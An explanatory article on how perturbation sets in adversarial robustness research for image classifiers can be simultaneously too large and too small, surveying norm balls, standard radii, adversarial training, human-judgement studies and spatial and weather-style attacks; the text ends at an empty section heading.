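# Perturbation sets in adversarial robustness: why they can be too large or too small

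## What is a perturbation set, and what does it stand in for?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could take a photograph that a good network labelled correctly, change its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and get a different label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and colleagues found similar attacks at about the same time. The study of classifiers that withstand such attacks is called adversarial robustness. Most of this work relies on a perturbation set, which is a set of changed versions of an input on which a robust model must keep its answer. The set stands in for all the changes that a person would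 say leave the picture's content the same, which are much harder to write down.

### From human judgement to a distance

Under the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any input x* that an attacker builds so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*), where f is the classifier and O is the oracle, the source of true labels for any input. This definition, from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), does not require the attacker's changes to be small. In practice, the oracle is the agreed judgement of people. It can also assign no label, as people would if asked which digit a picture of a shoe shows. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example with no perturbation, a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag for which a leading vision model returned only the tag "material".

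This definition is hard to use because O is a group of people, and people are slow and expensive. The most common defence generates a new attack image for every training example on every pass through the data, and even a small dataset may hold 60,000 training examples, so there are too many images for human judges to check. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how attackers make their images, and required human judges to look at every one. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating such unrestricted attacks, still defines success as a disagreement between the model and the label that people would most probably choose.

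Most researchers avoid the oracle by copying labels. They take a test image whose label they know, change it a little, and assume that the old label still holds. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described this openly as replacing the human labeller with a "heuristic labeler" that copies from nearby points. It leads to a second, narrower definition. For a correctly classified input x, an adversarial example is any x* such that

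$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the radius, the largest change allowed. All inputs within the radius form a norm ball around x. The definition no longer includes the oracle, and a computer can check both conditions in a fraction of a second.

Most of the literature uses one of three norms. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences), and L-infinity is the largest difference at any single pixel. For example, a striped image of four pixels in a row could have the values 0, 1, 0, 1, where each pixel ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white.

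| Changed image | What happened | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 1, 0, 1 | one pixel changed by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | every pixel changed by 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | the stripes moved one pixel sideways | 4 | 2 | 1 |

An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains the slightly faded stripes and excludes the image with one grey pixel. An L0 ball of radius 1 does the reverse. In all three norms, the shifted stripes are as far from the original as any four-pixel image can be, although most people would call them the same stripes.

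### Scoring a model, and training for the score

The standard measure of failure inside the ball is robust error. For a classifier f and test examples x with labels y, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta) \neq y\}\right].$$

The term inside the brackets equals 1 if the model gives any point in the ball an answer other than y, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the test set is the robust error, and one minus the robust error is the robust accuracy. The formula compares the model's answer at x + Δ with the label of x, not with the oracle's label at x + Δ.

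Computing this quantity exactly is intractable in general, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack searches the ball for an input that the model misclassifies. It may miss some, so the model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball and computes how changing each pixel would affect the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer). It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge, and repeats.

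Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a defence. Their version of adversarial training solves a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss and S for the perturbation set. PGD handles the inner maximum by finding a bad point near each training image, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum by adjusting the model to get that point right. The gains were large. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network with 99.2% accuracy fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack, while the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% under a much stronger attack of 100 steps and 20 restarts. On small colour photographs the trained network kept only 45.8%, against 87.3% on unaltered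 images.

Certified robustness relies on a mathematical proof that the model's answer is constant over the whole ball around an input. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack within the ball. Tramèr and colleagues examine one such model for digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% at L-infinity radius 0.4. For 87% of the test images, every point in the ball provably gets the same label as the original image, but the proof doesn't show that this label is correct everywhere in the ball.

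For models without a certificate, measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack, and for years many evaluations used attacks that were too weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. Two are PGD variants that set their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and the last uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defences. It made the search within the perturbation ball more reliable, but it takes the ball itself as given.

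### Where the radii come from

The conventional balls belong to three datasets. MNIST consists of grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 consists of colour thumbnails, 32 pixels on a side, in ten categories such as cats, trucks and ships. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual L-infinity radii are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. (The fractions come from digital storage, which typically divides that range into 255 steps.)

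The oldest argument for an L-infinity ball comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who pointed out in 2014 that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its output when every pixel changes by less than that. This is a sound argument for a very small ball, but not for one of radius 8/255, because a change of eight storage steps can carry information. For MNIST, they argued instead that nearly all pixels are either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate shifts of 0.25 in either direction, and people read such digits easily. Mądry and colleagues then trained at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They presented both numbers as experimental settings and did not derive them from any measurement of human judgement.

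Later papers reused these numbers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their AutoAttack scores, with radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these radii from the literature, stating the assumption that the true label "should stay the same" throughout the set. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, still uses radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

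The radius of a perturbation set has at least one hard upper limit. Mądry and colleagues noted that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, since no pixel value is further than 0.5 from the middle of the range. No classifier can then recover the label, so they took an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 as a sign of a weak attack. The report also shows how easily a radius can be set too large for the original label to apply to every image in the set.

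### The norm ball, the imperceptible set and the label-preserving set

Discussions of robustness often conflate three sets of images. The norm ball is the one a computer can check. The imperceptible set contains the changed versions of an image that a person cannot distinguish from the original. The label-preserving set contains the changed versions that the oracle labels the same as the original. A photograph of a cat with a moustache drawn on it is outside the imperceptible set but well inside the label-preserving set. Except for borderline images, imperceptible changes also preserve the label, so the imperceptible set is much smaller than the label-preserving set.

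The norm ball is a poor match for the imperceptible set because it leaves out some changes that people barely notice and includes others that they easily see. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, discuss two thumbnails that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. To a person the results look much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values differ, and the largest difference is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. A radius of 0.3, on the other hand, allows changes of nearly a third of the distance from black to white, which are easy to see on a digit. Even changes of 8/255 are easier to detect than their size suggests. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection algorithms catch AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 images at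 that radius almost every time. Detection by an algorithm is only indirect evidence about what people perceive, but an attacker who needed to stay hidden would not choose such images.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tests more directly whether people judge differences between images by a pixel norm. Participants altered one image in two different ways, stopping each time at the first noticeable difference. If people used such a norm, the two stopping points should be the same distance from the original under that norm. The distances differed, and the paper concludes that people probably use none of L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute differences), L2 or L-infinity.

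How much this matters depends on what the ball is for, and researchers disagree about that. Mądry and colleagues wanted the perturbation set to capture perceptual similarity, and named better notions of similarity as future work. Goodfellow calls the focus on imperceptibility a common misconception. In his view, the ball is meant to spread known labels over as much of the input space as possible, so its radius should be as large as possible without changing the class.

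The choice of norm follows from the same purpose. Goodfellow compares pairs of MNIST digits from different classes with a "4" covered in random noise of size 0.3. (The comparison leaves out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.) In L2, the closest pair, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart, while the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from its clean version, so an L2 ball large enough to include the noise would also include a 9. In L-infinity, the noisy 4 is only 0.3 away from its clean version, while the closest pair of different digits are 0.76 apart. This supports using L-infinity on MNIST, but the argument rests on one kind of noise and on distances between images in the dataset, and an attacker can construct a 9 that is closer than any in the dataset.

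Both camps must assume that the norm ball lies inside the label-preserving set, although the formula for robust error doesn't state this. Tramèr and colleagues write the assumption as O(x*) = O(x) whenever ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. It guarantees that a changed answer inside the ball is always a mistake. Wherever it fails, the training procedure teaches the model a wrong label, and the test then counts that label as correct. Experiments with human labellers have found digits for which the assumption fails at commonly used radii, and there is a general argument that no single radius can be right for every kind of change.

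### Do attackers stay inside the ball?

Many papers also use the norm ball to make a claim about security, presenting it as a description of what an attacker can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for such attackers. They found that well over fifty papers shared what they call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may add a change of bounded norm. They then sorted realistic attackers by what limits them.

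Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which an attacker needed the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. Pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match only need to keep it watchable, so they crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can compose the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A malware author needs the program to run but can rewrite the code in endless ways that preserve its function. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera. Subtlety often helps, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who cannot manage it will usually go ahead anyway.

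The paper criticises an example often used to motivate small perturbations, a stop sign that an attacker has subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker. The paper also describes what it calls the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images.

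Gilmer and colleagues also tried attacks outside the standard rules on the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its own perturbation ball. When they altered only background pixels away from the digit's strokes, leaving the digit clear, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

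The objection is strong against papers that claim to secure real systems, but weaker against the use of norm balls in basic research. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, defends that use in a footnote. The original hope was that methods that solved this easily scored toy problem would also work on harder ones. By 2018 Goodfellow considered the outcome disappointing, because the best defences optimised the score directly and did not generalise beyond the ball.

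Croce and colleagues concede much of this but still argue that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness. This is reasonable when the ball lies wholly inside the label-preserving set. If the ball extends beyond that set, a correct classifier has to change its answer within the ball, and the standard score counts that change as an error.

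## How can one perturbation set be too small and too large at once?

A perturbation set is too large if it contains an image whose true label has changed, and too small if it leaves out a harmless variant of the original. For norm balls, often no radius avoids both faults, because the nearest image of another class can be closer to the original than many harmless variants are. Any ball wide enough to include those variants also includes the image of the other class.

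### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues build this argument on two kinds of error. A sensitivity adversarial example is the familiar kind, where the model's answer changes although the true label does not. An invariance adversarial example is the reverse. For a correctly classified input x, it is any x* such that

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \quad O(x^*) \neq \bot, \quad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

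The symbol ⊥ means that the oracle assigns no label. If someone turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels and the model still classifies it as a 3, the changed image is an invariance adversarial example.

The definition needs both restrictions. Without the limit on distance, an attacker could start from an 8 and submit any unaltered digit of another class that the model mistakes for an 8. The exclusion of ⊥ rules out a digit that has faded to uniform grey, since no answer would be right.

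If every change of size ε or less preserves the true label, the ball of radius ε contains no invariance examples, and the two kinds of error remain separate. When that assumption fails, a defence against one kind can produce the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant classifier, which gives the same answer to every input, as the extreme case. No attack can change its answer, but its answer also stays the same whenever the true label changes. It would still have a high robust error, because that measure also counts mistakes on unaltered inputs.

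A nearly perfect classifier can have both faults as well. Jacobsen and colleagues used an artificial task in 500 dimensions, where every input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The right way to tell which sphere an input is on is to measure its distance from the centre. They studied a classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates when it measures this distance and still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points right.

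An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere so that more of its length lies in the ten unused coordinates. The classifier then computes a shorter distance and labels the point "inner", which is a sensitivity error. An attacker can also increase only the unused coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer sphere. The computed distance stays the same, so the classifier still labels the point "inner", which is now an invariance error. Both errors occur because the classifier ignores the same ten coordinates, but sensitivity attacks work only on the outer sphere and invariance attacks only on the inner one. A test with only one kind of attack therefore misses some of the errors.

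### Why no radius works

The class-change distance of an input x with label y is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

This can overstate the safe radius, since an image may lose its label before it acquires another.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to it than any input with a different label. Otherwise there is distance-oracle misalignment. An input right beside a class border breaks alignment, because some input from another class is closer to it than most of its own class. Almost any simple distance is therefore misaligned for some inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. In practice, the important quantity is how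 far label-preserving changes extend beyond ε*(x).

At an input x where the distance is misaligned, some harmless variant of x is at least as far away as the nearest input of another class, which is at distance ε*(x). If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), the harmless variant is outside the ball, and the model may misclassify it. If the radius is ε*(x) or more, the input of another class is inside the ball, and a model that is constant on the ball misclassifies that input.

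A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let the true label be the sign of the first coordinate, so the second coordinate is irrelevant, and let x be the point (0.3, 0). Moving x to (0.3, 0.8) is harmless and has length 0.8, while moving it to (−0.01, 0) changes the label and has length 0.31. Every ball around x that covers the harmless move therefore also contains the label-changing one. Switching from L2 to L-infinity or L0 does not help, because L-infinity gives the same two lengths and L0 gives both moves a length of 1, since each changes one coordinate.

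### Certain errors above the class-change distance, possible errors below it

A perturbation set that is too large forces a robust model to make errors. If a model is right at (0.3, 0) and constant on the ball of radius 0.8 around that point, it must answer "positive" at (−0.01, 0), where the true label is negative. No architecture or training data can prevent this, because the error follows from those two conditions. If the model is right at (0.3, 0), a certificate of robustness there also proves that it is wrong at (−0.01, 0).

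With a radius of 0.25, the guarantee does not cover (0.3, 0.8). The correct model, which predicts "positive" whenever the first coordinate is above zero, classifies that point correctly. Another model might predict "positive" only when the first coordinate exceeds half the second. Its decision boundary passes about 0.27 from x, so it is also constant on the ball, but it misclassifies (0.3, 0.8). Robustness at radius 0.25 gives no reason to prefer either model, so choosing between them requires something else, such as more varied training data.

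This is a reason to err on the side of a small radius, although Tramèr and colleagues found more invariance errors on digits even after training at small radii. But a small ball constrains the model very little outside the ball. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave in that region in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained at L-infinity radius 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two of the models. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 85% to 87% of the time, but matched each model's answer only 49% to 51% of the time.

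The four models had to average 50% agreement with people, since exactly one of two conflicting answers can match a person's choice. In the experiment, none of the four matched people's choices more often than the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. The pictures are not altered copies of photographs, so these figures do not measure how often harmless changes cause errors, but they do support Reznik and colleagues' argument that norm-ball training gives no direct guidance on where class borders should lie outside the balls.

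### The same argument in pixels

A colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Raising every value by 8/255 makes the picture slightly brighter, a change with an L2 size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Shifting only the 48 values in a patch of 4 by 4 pixels by 0.25 is a change with an L2 size of √48 × 0.25, or about 1.73, but it is enough to erase a small object, such as a distant bird that differs from the sky by a quarter of the range.

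| Norm | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One 4 by 4 patch shifted by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 1,024 | 16 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L-infinity | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In L2 the two changes are practically the same size, and in L0 the harmless one is 64 times larger. Only in L-infinity is the harmless change smaller, which fits Goodfellow's argument for using that norm on MNIST.

The advantage disappears when the object is faint. If the bird differs from a foggy sky by only 0.05, erasing it is an L-infinity change of 0.05, which is smaller than the harmless change of brightening the whole picture by 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case from earlier work in which a change of L-infinity size 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size doesn't change what the picture shows.

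A thumbnail without its bird may have no label, which would not count as a change of class. In two ImageNet photographs from the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues instead replaced one object with another. They changed a goldfinch to a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab to a strawberry at a distance of 22. They also show each original photograph with random noise of the same L2 size, which people cannot see. A classifier should ignore the noise and respond to the new object, but any L2 ball around the original that contains one altered image also contains the other. They add that the problem will arise in any dataset with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

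These examples are hand-picked, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found the same contrast in an experiment with 119 people, reported in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. At that resolution, two ImageNet images are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and they estimated that people's answers stay stable under random changes of up to 30. They then used an adversarially trained network to choose changes of that size. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine animal categories.

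About 90% of participants' answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes generated using an ordinary network had hardly any effect on people. Participants could not answer "none of these", so the 90% includes pictures that merely became unrecognisable. The 60% is therefore the better guide to real changes of class. Gaziv and colleagues describe the results as disruptions of human perception. But if people's agreed judgement defines the true label, many of these pictures have changed class, and a robust model should change its answer too.

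### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif and colleagues describe the two faults as failures of necessity and sufficiency. If closeness in a norm were necessary for two images to look similar, the ball would contain every similar image, and if it were sufficient, every image in the ball would look similar. The two rotated and shifted thumbnails show that closeness is not necessary, since they look similar to the originals but lie at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43.

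To test sufficiency, they ran one online study for each of the three usual norms. Each study split its participants into three groups, and each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten categories. The first group saw unaltered images. The second saw images that an attack had altered to fool a robust model from Mądry and colleagues, without trying to fool people. The third saw images altered to fool both people and the model, at a similar or equal distance from the originals. No one saw two versions of the same image, so a fall in accuracy shows that the alteration changed what people took the image to be.

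The L0 study used 75 MNIST digits. A member of the team edited them by hand, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, compared with 4.90% for the attack aimed only at the model. The other two studies used 100 CIFAR-10 thumbnails each, one at an L2 distance of 6 and the other at an L-infinity distance of 0.1. In these two studies, some attacks raised the image's structural similarity to the original (SSIM), a standard score that compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and others lowered it.

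| Study | Participants | Accuracy on unaltered images | Altered to fool the model only | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, thumbnails | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, thumbnails | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

(The groups add up to 399 people, although the published abstract by Sharif and colleagues gives 299.)

The L0 result is the most convincing, because people evidently saw a different digit. None of the 75 edited digits kept its original label in a majority vote, and people were nearly as confident about them as about unaltered digits (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). On the thumbnails, confidence fell from above 4 to about 3, which suggests that many images had become hard to recognise without looking like anything else.

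The distances used in the thumbnail studies also limit what we can conclude from them. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, and at that distance even the attack aimed only at the model lowered people's accuracy. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted limit for L2 and chose 6 by trial. They acknowledge that a smaller threshold might be enough for similarity, although attacks might then fail to fool the models. They claim that the ball allows perceptible changes, but stress that the changes in earlier papers' adversarial images may well have been imperceptible.

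### Wrong shape and wrong radius

A norm ball can fail to match the label-preserving set for two reasons, which call for different repairs. One is that the ball has the wrong shape. In the two-dimensional example, the label-preserving set is everything to the right of a vertical line, and no disc can match that region. A tall, narrow rectangle would fit much better. One that allowed changes of up to 0.25 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second would include the harmless point (0.3, 0.8) and exclude (−0.01, 0).

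The other cause is using one radius for inputs at different distances from the class border. Around the point (0.05, 0), the same rectangle crosses the border, while around (2, 0) it leaves out many harmless moves to the left. Giving each point its own radius would keep its disc from crossing the border, but the disc around (0.3, 0) would still leave out (0.3, 0.8).

Real images also vary widely in how much change they can take. Erasing the bird in the thumbnail had an L2 size of 1.73. An object with the same contrast that fills half the picture has 1,536 values, and erasing it has a size of about 9.8. Since the standard score penalises even a correct change of answer inside the ball, the robust error of a perfect classifier f satisfies

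$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) \ge \Pr\left[\varepsilon^*(x) \le \varepsilon\right].$$

The right-hand side is the share of test inputs whose class-change distance is at most the radius. It is zero only if the radius is below the smallest class-change distance in the test set, so a single borderline image can limit the radius for all the others.

Sharif and colleagues consider a separate threshold for each image, but note that it would have to be set automatically or by a person judging every image. Separate thresholds would still not correct the shape of the perturbation set. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tests this by allowing every image its own threshold and every possible value of p, the exponent that distinguishes L1, L2 and the other norms. Under any of these norms, two changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount are the same size, so if the norm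 matched human perception, people should begin to notice both at the same point.

The 42 participants noticed smaller shifts in some sets of 288 colour values than in others. On a photograph of a cat, they noticed a shift in 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 steps out of 255, but at 37 steps when the 288 values lay around the cat's eyes. On a panda, the median was 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values and 31 steps for all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels.

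That experiment measured what people notice, so it is direct evidence only about the imperceptible set. The goldfinch and hermit crab examples show that a set meant to preserve labels has the same fault. In each example, the new object and the invisible noise change the same photograph by the same amount, so a set of any radius includes both changes or neither.

As Sharif and colleagues point out, combining several balls is not enough either. The union of two balls contains every label-changing image that either ball contains, and their intersection leaves out every harmless change that either ball leaves out.

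## What does robustness inside a norm ball leave unprotected?

Training on a norm ball makes a classifier robust to small changes in pixel values. Many changes that people regard as harmless, such as tilting a photograph, alter pixel values far more than the usual radii allow. Norm-robust models have almost no protection against some of these changes and partial protection against others.

### Rotations and shifts

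Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. (Without such limits this perturbation set would be too large as well, since turning a 6 upside down gives a 9.) The attacker chooses only an angle and two shifts, so it can feasibly try every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 versions of each image, and look for one that the model gets wrong. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Under this attack, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

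The usual norm balls exclude rotated, shifted and scaled images. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) applied these transformations to every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the results stayed within the commonly used norm limits. A robust accuracy score therefore doesn't directly measure how well a model classifies such images.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured how much norm training helps anyway. Their MNIST network, trained at L-infinity radius 0.3, kept 91.4% accuracy under attacks inside the ball but only 0.2% under rotations and shifts. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at radius 4/255, kept 71.0% and 8.9%. Ordinary networks scored 0.0% and 5.9% on the rotated and shifted images, so norm training made almost no difference. (Engstrom and colleagues used a different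 MNIST network, which may explain why theirs kept 26%.)

Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on rotations and shifts classified 94.6% of the rotated images correctly on MNIST and 82.5% on CIFAR-10, so the images were not too hard to classify. But the same networks had 0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks.

### Weather, colour and other distortions

Norm training helps more against some other distortions. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked 48 models that classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Most of the models had not been trained on the distortions used, which included fog, snow, elastic warping, striped noise and the blocky errors of JPEG compression. Each attack adjusts its distortion to cause a mistake. The fog attack, for example, tunes the parameters of a standard algorithm for drawing fog. The tuned distortions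 are much more effective than random ones. The snow attack causes more errors than heavy random snowfall, even though its snowflakes are fainter.

Kang and colleagues score a model against an attack by adding up its accuracy at six attack strengths and dividing by the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained against that attack reach at the same strengths. A score of 100 means the model does as well as those networks. The last column of the table averages this score over the five distortions and an L1 attack.

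| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, radius 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, radius 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, radius 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, radius about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training at radius 4/255 triples the score on unforeseen attacks, so the benefit extends beyond the ball, but the score is still less than half of what a network prepared for each attack would get. Increasing the radius from 4/255 to 32/255 raises the L-infinity score by 16 points but lowers the score on unforeseen attacks by more than 10. Lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of this fall, since that accuracy drops by about a sixth and the score by a quarter. A researcher who looked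 only at the L-infinity score would choose a radius of 16/255, which is worse than 4/255 on both unforeseen attacks and unaltered images.

The evidence on recolouring concerns ordinary networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which changing hue and saturation, but not brightness, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. People still recognise the recoloured objects because their shapes stay the same.

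Zimmerli and colleagues also overlaid photographs with semi-transparent coloured patterns. Six people chose the correct category out of ten more than 93% of the time at every pattern strength, while most of the five models often did much worse even with the faintest pattern. Training a network on such patterns helped it cope with new shapes but not with new colours. So protection can be narrow even when the changes used in training aren't defined by a norm.

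### A task where one kind of robustness rules out another

An obvious remedy is to train on every kind of harmless change that anyone can list. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in a simple statistical model this can fail completely. Each example in their model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

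The feature x₀ is a strong clue to the label. Each of the others is a random number whose average is shifted slightly towards the right label. Individually they are very weak clues, but together they are informative. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, for example, each weak feature has an average of 0.02 in the direction of the label. Its sign alone is right about 51% of the time, while the sign of their sum is right about 98% of the time.

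The weak features and x₀ are vulnerable to different attacks. An L-infinity attack of size 0.04 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, so that together they indicate the wrong label, but it barely changes x₀. An L1 attack of size 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1, but it can change the sum of the weak features, typically around 200, by only 2. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the L-infinity attack and fails under the L1 attack, and a classifier that relies on the sum does the reverse.

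The theorem states that no classifier can do well against both L-infinity and L1 attacks. If the L-infinity radius is 2η and the L1 radius is 2, the average of the two robust errors is at least 1/2 for every classifier. The proof uses an L-infinity attack that reverses all the weak features and an L1 attack that reverses x₀. After either attack, x₀ and the weak features suggest opposite labels. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when x₀ looks positive and the weak features look negative, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 when x₀ looks negative and the weak features look positive.

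Under the L-infinity attack, a positive example keeps a positive-looking x₀ and acquires negative-looking weak features, so the classifier is right with probability p. A negative example ends up with the opposite conflict, and the classifier is right with probability 1 − q. Under the L1 attack the two cases change places. The accuracies are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + 1 - q), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - p), \qquad A_\infty + A_1 = 1 .$$

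The average accuracy is exactly 1/2 whatever the classifier does, and a stronger attack could only lower it. A constant classifier does equally well.

A second theorem covers rotations and shifts. The features now sit on a grid like pixels, and x₀ varies a little around y. The weak features are interchangeable, so a small rotation or shift only moves the strong feature to one of N places. With shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, N is 49. If a classifier relies on the strong feature, the attack can move that feature to where the classifier expects a weak one. Ignoring all N places leaves only weak features, which the L-infinity attack reverses. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

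The first theorem holds because the two attacks turn examples of opposite classes into the same kind of input, which also limits what it implies about real images. The bound applies to any rule that gives each input one label, including an oracle, so no oracle could treat both changes as harmless. The two perturbation sets together are therefore too large for the theorem's task. People can read both a slightly tilted digit and a digit with faint noise, so the theorem does not rule out a network that does both. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data. They hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the distribution's features.

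### Training on several sets at once

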